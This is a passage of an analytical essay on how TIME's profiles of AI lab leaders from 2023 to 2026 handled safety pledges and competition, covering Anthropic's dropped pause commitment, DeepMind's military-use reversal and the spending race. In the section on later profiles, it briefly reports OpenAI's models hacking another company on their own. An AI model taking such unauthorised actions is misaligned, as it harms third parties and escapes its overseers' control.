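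Anthropic gives its reasons at more length in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that its models had not crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

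Under the new policy, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters and access controls meant to stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons. It turned many of the stronger future measures into recommendations for the industry. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals that it described as "not hard commitments".

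Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in building AI that could fit two years of AI progress into one, but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither situation includes a close race among careless companies, when a pause would be hardest and many people worried about AI would most want one.

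Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had said so, though he accepted that people could easily have thought it was binding itself. Williams and Freund faulted the company for letting people believe the pause was binding. They also argued that a real pause would have sent a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report admitting high risk while defending a launch would not. Still, they came to view the change more favorably, since they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow.

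Much of the disagreement depends on whether the world is safer with Anthropic at the front of AI development. If it is, falling behind would be a loss, and the company's argument is a serious one. But if Anthropic behaves much like its rivals even at the front, the public would lose little from a pause, and the argument mainly protects the company. An early version of this question appears in the 2023 profile, where Dario Amodei told TIME he hoped that Anthropic's existence would cause other organizations "to become more like us". Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted similar safety frameworks. Less than three years after the profile, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it could not rely on the others to pause too.

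Chris Painter, a director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, welcomed the risk reports. But in comments included in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he warned that the change could lead to a "frog-boiling" effect, in which small, reasonable-sounding steps take the company somewhere it would once have refused to go. By July, Anthropic had adopted *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the policy's fourth revision since February.

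The harshest criticism came on November 18, 2026, from the Center for AI Safety, which had also organized the extinction statement that both Amodeis signed in 2023. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that they included Nobel and Turing prize winners as well as a well-known advocate of faster AI development who uses the name Beff Jezos online. Signatories with such different views are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

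The statement also says Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It is fair to say Anthropic weakened its pledges, at least for the safeguards it had promised for future models, but the February change was not quiet, because Anthropic published it in full and discussed it with TIME.

Amodei has since supported a remedy that matches the company's reasoning. In July 2026 he and more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Those tools would make a joint slowdown easier, but the statement doesn't commit any of the signers' companies to one.

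### Google DeepMind's pledge against military use

DeepMind's best-known promise was a clause against military use, which Hassabis obtained from Google in 2014 and Google later abandoned. By 2025 Google's customers included the US and Israeli militaries. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview that accompanied Hassabis's place on the general TIME100, Perrigo (2025) asked him whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI.

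"No, I don't think so," Hassabis answered. He said that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, so DeepMind needed to work with governments. He added that freely downloadable models were now nearly as good as the best private ones, so anyone could already use that kind of AI for anything. He said DeepMind would focus its specialized work on areas such as cyber defense and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help.

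Hassabis also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because DeepMind had always required the benefits of a project to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. This is the weakest part of his answer, because replacing a ban with a test of benefits against harms is a change of principle, even if the danger in the world justifies it. Under the test, someone can argue for military work that a ban would rule out however good the case for it looked. His point about downloadable models is better, though it applies least to DeepMind's most advanced systems, which a military would have most reason to buy.

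Perrigo asked directly about the broken promise, so readers learned of it before they read the defense for breaking it. TIME had not done this with OpenAI's 20% commitment. In the published version, which TIME condensed, Perrigo then moves on to ask whether AI will seek power.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta alongside DeepMind among the companies that gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

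### Commitments in the later profiles

The later profiles contain little as specific as the 20% pledge. In the 2026 entry for Altman, Brockman and Mark Chen, the passage translated by the Russian site Vesti mentions a new emphasis on safety and alignment but gives no amount, deadline or condition. By then OpenAI had a written policy for dangerous models, of the kind TIME had credited it with adopting after Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked another company on their own. Later that month, a few weeks before the list came out, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that experts thought the company might have passed the point at which its policy called for a temporary halt.

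Musk's 2026 profile describes the stronger safeguards xAI adopted to fix Grok. TIME also noted the company's low rank in the same Future of Life Institute index, which gave xAI a failing grade. This gave readers an outside assessment, which the 2023 profile of Altman and the 2024 profile of Amodei did not offer for the promises they praised.

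## How the profiles presented competition between the labs

When labs weaken a promise, they often blame their rivals, though nobody forced them to start competing. TIME's profiles from 2023 and 2024 report three arguments from lab leaders for building AI quickly even though they say it could end in catastrophe. Altman argues that society copes best when companies release AI gradually. Dario Amodei argues that safety researchers need to study the most powerful models. He and his sister Daniela also argue that a careful lab can make its rivals more careful.

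### Altman's case for gradual release

In TIME's 2023 profile, Altman argues that people adapt well to a technology once they can see and use it, and that governments and the public can't decide what they want from AI while companies keep it in the laboratory. He concludes that a lab should "put technology out into the world so people can see it", as long as each release is safe and only a modest step beyond the last.

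The argument depends on society having time to adapt to each step, and a lab can't control the timing once its rivals join in. Perrigo supplied evidence for this objection in *Inside Anthropic*, his 2024 article on the company, where he wrote that ChatGPT set off "a frenzy of hype and investment" across the technology industry. ChatGPT's release gave people their first chance to adapt, but it also reduced the time they would have before the next step.

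Altman could reply that governments would have been slower to act if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private. In the 2023 profile, Perrigo cited new American and British initiatives and a plan by the G7 group of wealthy democracies to coordinate on safeguards. Faster government action is a real benefit and the best part of Altman's case, but it is less useful if governments later change course, as the American government did in 2025.

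ChatGPT had been out for less than a year when Perrigo judged that events had proved Altman right "at least so far". Most of the spending that ChatGPT prompted came later.

### Amodei's case for building the most powerful models

TIME's 2024 profile of Dario Amodei begins with the scaling laws, which he helped discover. They describe how AI systems reliably improve when developers give them more data and computing power. Perrigo wrote that the finding gave companies the confidence to invest enormous sums, and that as data and computing power spread, AI becomes harder to hold back even if it turns out to be dangerous.

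Amodei argues that somebody will probably build very powerful AI whatever a careful lab does, and that researchers can only find out how dangerous it is, and how to make it safe, by experimenting on models that powerful. He concludes that a lab that cares about safety should build them, and go "right up to the threshold of danger", as Perrigo put it.

Anthropic's Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable public model when it came out in March 2024, which gave rivals a new model to match. Critics quoted in *Inside Anthropic* objected that by creating such models, Anthropic adds to the competitive pressure that makes AI dangerous. Amodei replied that the dangers are "an empirical question" and that somebody has to gather the evidence. He told Perrigo that if making AI safe turned out to be nearly impossible, he would want proof strong enough to take to governments, which he didn't think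 he had in 2024.

That is a good reason to build powerful models, but a much weaker reason to sell them. Anthropic had already built one without selling it right away. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the first Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Worried about setting off a race, he kept it inside the company for more safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo estimated that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei said he suspected it was the right decision, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

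Anthropic could study Claude without customers, but it needed money to build Claude's successors. Amodei said that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected models trained in 2024 to cost about $1 billion, and on the same trend the next generation would cost about $10 billion. A lab that wants to stay at the frontier for the sake of research therefore has to find investors or sell its product, probably both.

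Perrigo had this commercial interest in mind when he remarked in the 2024 profile that Amodei's argument was "also good for business". The remark is fair, but whether Anthropic profits from the argument doesn't affect whether it is sound. A profit motive is a reason to check the reasoning carefully, and the profile gives readers little to check it with. Perrigo left out the critics' point about competitive pressure, which he had reported a few months earlier. He also left out the chatbot that Anthropic held back, which is the best evidence that Amodei would give up money for safety.

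Amodei was franker about the pressure in TIME's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Being an Underdog* (2024), a longer extract from the interview he gave for *Inside Anthropic*. Asked whether it was responsible to rely on imperfect safety techniques when the risks were so high, he said he would prefer an ideal world, but companies and nations were competing. He thought the world might stop briefly, in extraordinary circumstances, if someone proved the risks were real. He also said it might be good for the world, in some ways, if AI models stopped improving with scale, because "it would restrain everyone at the same time."

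This defense, that a lab cannot stop alone, makes powerful models something to regret, whereas the profile presented them as desirable because research needs them. The interview's introduction also described the competition as a race that Amodei himself feared "could end badly". The profile, published less than three months later, has no comparable sentence about the race.

Anthropic's revenue soon far exceeded the nearly $850 million it had expected for 2024. In July 2025, Fortune's *Dario and Daniela Amodei* put its annualized revenue at a reported $4 billion. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) reported that by that December investors valued the company at $183 billion and its focus on safety was helping it win large corporate customers. This made Perrigo's joke more accurate, because safety was now helping Anthropic's business as well as serving as its argument for building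 AI.

### The hope that rivals will copy a careful lab

The Amodeis' other argument appears in TIME's 2023 profile of the pair, where Dario called Anthropic's influence on other organizations "part of our theory of change". They argue that companies copy successful competitors, but will notice a careful lab only if its products are among the best. If that lab does well, other companies will conclude that being careful is good for business. A careful lab should therefore compete hard, in what Dario calls a "race to the top". He also hopes that governments will eventually write the practices the labs come to share into law.

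Amodei used the prisoner's dilemma to explain the problem he wants to solve. Two prisoners can each stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both betray than if they both stay silent. In Amodei's version, the labs are the prisoners and the market rewards whichever lab takes risks. He told Perrigo that he wanted to change the incentives so that the dilemma no longer existed.

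But Perrigo also listed several ways in which having to keep up with its rivals could make Anthropic more like them. New investors might demand changes to its structure as a public benefit corporation, which lets its board weigh its mission against profit, and the company might have to sell Claude more aggressively. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, warned that voluntary safety policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive."

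Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, answered that the company was betting it could show that "a safer technology makes more money". If he is right, rivals will copy Anthropic out of self-interest. This is plausible for businesses that want a chatbot they can trust with their customers, but much less so when safety means delaying a launch. Anthropic delayed one in 2022, and OpenAI reaped the commercial benefit. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its promise to pause is further evidence for Strait's view.

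TIME treated this argument most favorably. In the 2024 profile, Perrigo credited Anthropic with setting an example on safety policies, then ended with Amodei's quote about making safety "a positive, rather than something that hurts us". He included no critic, although he had quoted one, Strait, that spring. Hassabis made a milder version of the claim at the end of his profile on the same list, telling Pillay that DeepMind would try to be "as good a role model as we can be" in how it deploys AI.

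### Chips, conflicts of interest and products in 2024

TIME's 2024 profile of Altman presents the race mostly as an achievement. Perrigo wrote that OpenAI had "remained out ahead of the AI race" and cited a public chatbot leaderboard. The profile ends with one of Altman's favorite sayings, about success and not giving up.

Perrigo also reported on what he called Altman's "audacious" attempt to raise up to $7 trillion from investors to build a new manufacturer of advanced chips and loosen Nvidia's hold on the market. The plan is directly relevant to Altman's case for gradual release, because a vast new supply of chips would let every lab train larger models sooner. Perrigo had set out that case a year earlier, but he didn't ask whether the plan was consistent with it. Most readers would have taken the plan as a sign of ambition.

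He was more critical of Altman's personal finances. Altman held no equity in OpenAI and drew a small salary, but he had large private stakes in many of OpenAI's customers and collaborators. If OpenAI signed a generous contract with a company that Altman partly owned, he could profit even if the deal was bad for OpenAI. He also gained when the AI industry expanded, which gave him a personal interest in moving fast.

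Bret Taylor, the new chair of OpenAI's board, said that Altman had disclosed all the investments to the board, in line with company policy. Disclosure lets the board exclude Altman from a particular decision, but it doesn't show that the board did so, and it doesn't address his financial interest in the industry as a whole. Perrigo reported Taylor's defense without comment one paragraph after the accusation, listing it among the reasons Altman looked secure in his job.

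Pillay's profile of Hassabis barely mentions the race between the labs and doesn't name a single competitor. Hassabis said that as DeepMind's research matured, it could develop "AI-first products" for Google services such as YouTube, Chrome and Android. Pillay added that advanced systems could then reach everyday users quickly, and treated this as good news. Hassabis had asked his competitors to slow down in a January 2023 TIME article, so the speed of Google's releases was an obvious subject to ask him about.

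### Spending and hiring in 2025

By the third list, money had become the main evidence of influence. In TIME's 2025 profile of Musk, Booth wrote that xAI had joined the race later than its rivals and "spent aggressively to compete". In 122 days, the company turned an abandoned factory in Memphis into what Booth called the world's largest supercomputer, then doubled its Nvidia processors to 200,000. In July it raised $10 billion, including a reported $2 billion from SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. It also won a Defense Department contract worth nearly $200 million.

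Booth presented this as a qualified success. He noted that Grok had at least 35 million monthly users while ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and he wrote that xAI's "rapid rise" had raised concerns about the pollution and the chatbot's praise of Hitler. That phrase links the harms to xAI's speed, which few of the profiles do. Booth didn't say whether xAI had skipped any safety work to catch up.

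Time (2025) compared the market for AI researchers to professional sports in the editors' introduction to its 2025 list, saying that companies courted them "like NBA All-Stars". The list included Zuckerberg and two of the people he had hired for Meta, Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman. The comparison is probably accurate about the pay, but it makes the rivalry sound like entertainment, in which the worst outcome is that a team loses.

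The editors were more cautious about spending. They wrote that investment in computer-processing equipment was growing at nearly four times the rate of the economy, and that it was "too soon to tell" whether this was for better or worse. They also cited an estimate by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the list, that planned spending could be 25 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation. The editors used the comparison to show scale, though some readers will also have remembered that the Manhattan Project was a race to build a weapon.

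The magazine described the race as a danger elsewhere in the same issue. According to the contents page of Time (2025) for September 8, the list was followed by a Perrigo feature about how American and Chinese firms racing toward AGI could expose the world to "a new kind of threat". Another feature covered public anger over data centers and electricity prices. People who bought the magazine could read both features alongside the profiles, but those who followed a link to a single profile would see only that profile.

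### The Architects of AI

One of TIME's two Person of the Year covers in December 2025 showed rivals in AI as members of the same construction crew. It imitated a famous photograph of workers eating lunch on a steel beam high above New York. Fortune (2025) identified the eight people on the cover, who included Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg.

Jacobs, TIME's editor in chief, wrote that 2025 was the year when it became clear that there would be "no turning back or opting out", as quoted in Axios' *AI architects are Time magazine's 2025 "Person of the Year"* (2025). This was TIME's own claim, and it is very close to a premise that Amodei needs, that powerful AI will arrive whether or not any one lab builds it.

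Jacobs's claim that there is "no opting out" is true of individuals, since no single worker or company can stop AI by abstaining. It is much more doubtful for governments acting together. Jacobs seems to have allowed for this, since he also wrote, according to Axios, that "humanity will determine AI's path forward". Newsday reported that TIME had deliberately chosen the people who "imagined, designed, and built AI", which also implies that somebody made decisions. But readers who remember only the more memorable phrase, "no opting out", will probably think the race is beyond anyone's control.

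The cover story was much more critical of the race. *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year* (Campbell, Chow and Perrigo, 2025) described how debate about using AI responsibly "gave way to a sprint to deploy it as fast as possible". In his first week back in office, Donald Trump scrapped his predecessor's more cautious AI policies and announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centers for OpenAI. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta planned to spend a combined $370 billion that year on data centers and other infrastructure. Altman had reportedly sought about 19 times that sum for chips.

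Campbell also explained why some analysts feared a crash. Nvidia announced plans to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, and a day later OpenAI announced a deal worth more than $300 billion for Oracle to build data centers and fill them with Nvidia's chips. The same money could pass from Nvidia to OpenAI to Oracle and back to Nvidia, making each company look more valuable. OpenAI expected to lose $9 billion in 2025. A company in that position has a strong reason to release products quickly, whatever its leaders think about risk.

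Competition with China was the other main explanation for the hurry. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled American ones and had apparently needed far less computing power. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, called it "a wake-up call". Time's *PERSON OF THE YEAR* (2025) describes DeepSeek's release on the day of Trump's inauguration, then describes Altman and two other executives announcing an investment at the White House the next day. That order can make the American plan look like a response to the Chinese release, although an investment of that size takes more than a day to arrange.

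By its end, the cover story clearly presents the race as a danger. Campbell wrote that the risk-averse were "no longer in the driver's seat" and that humanity was speeding along "all gas no brakes". The story also cites polls in which Americans preferred safer development even if it was slower. This fits poorly with Jacobs's phrase, because it suggests that many people would like to slow down and that nobody in charge is giving them that option.

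### The race in the 2026 profiles

In August 2026 TIME's profile of Musk again focused on his business achievements, and Perrigo opened it with Musk's "big swings". Musk had merged xAI into SpaceX and taken the combined company public in June at a valuation of $1.7 trillion, in the largest stock-market launch in history. SpaceX then announced plans to buy Cursor, a start-up that makes an AI coding tool, for $60 billion. Perrigo wrote that the deal would give Musk "key firepower" in perhaps the most strategically vital AI capability.

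He didn't explain why coding is vital. One reason appears in the cover story from eight months earlier, where Campbell reported that Anthropic's engineers used Claude to help build its next versions and that Claude wrote up to 90% of its own code. A lab with the best coding models can develop AI faster, including its later models. That is a large commercial advantage, and it is also why many people who worry about loss of control watch coding ability closely. The profile mentions the advantage but not the worry about control.

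The 2026 list also reflects how much the race now depends on computing power. At least six of the 23 entries under Leaders in Time (2026) went to people who run companies that make chips or rent out computing power: Broadcom, SMIC, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave and Nscale. This counts against the theory that TIME left out the head of Nvidia because it had lost interest in suppliers.

Altman and the Amodeis each claimed that their way of competing would improve the outcome. Musk made no such claim in his 2026 profile.
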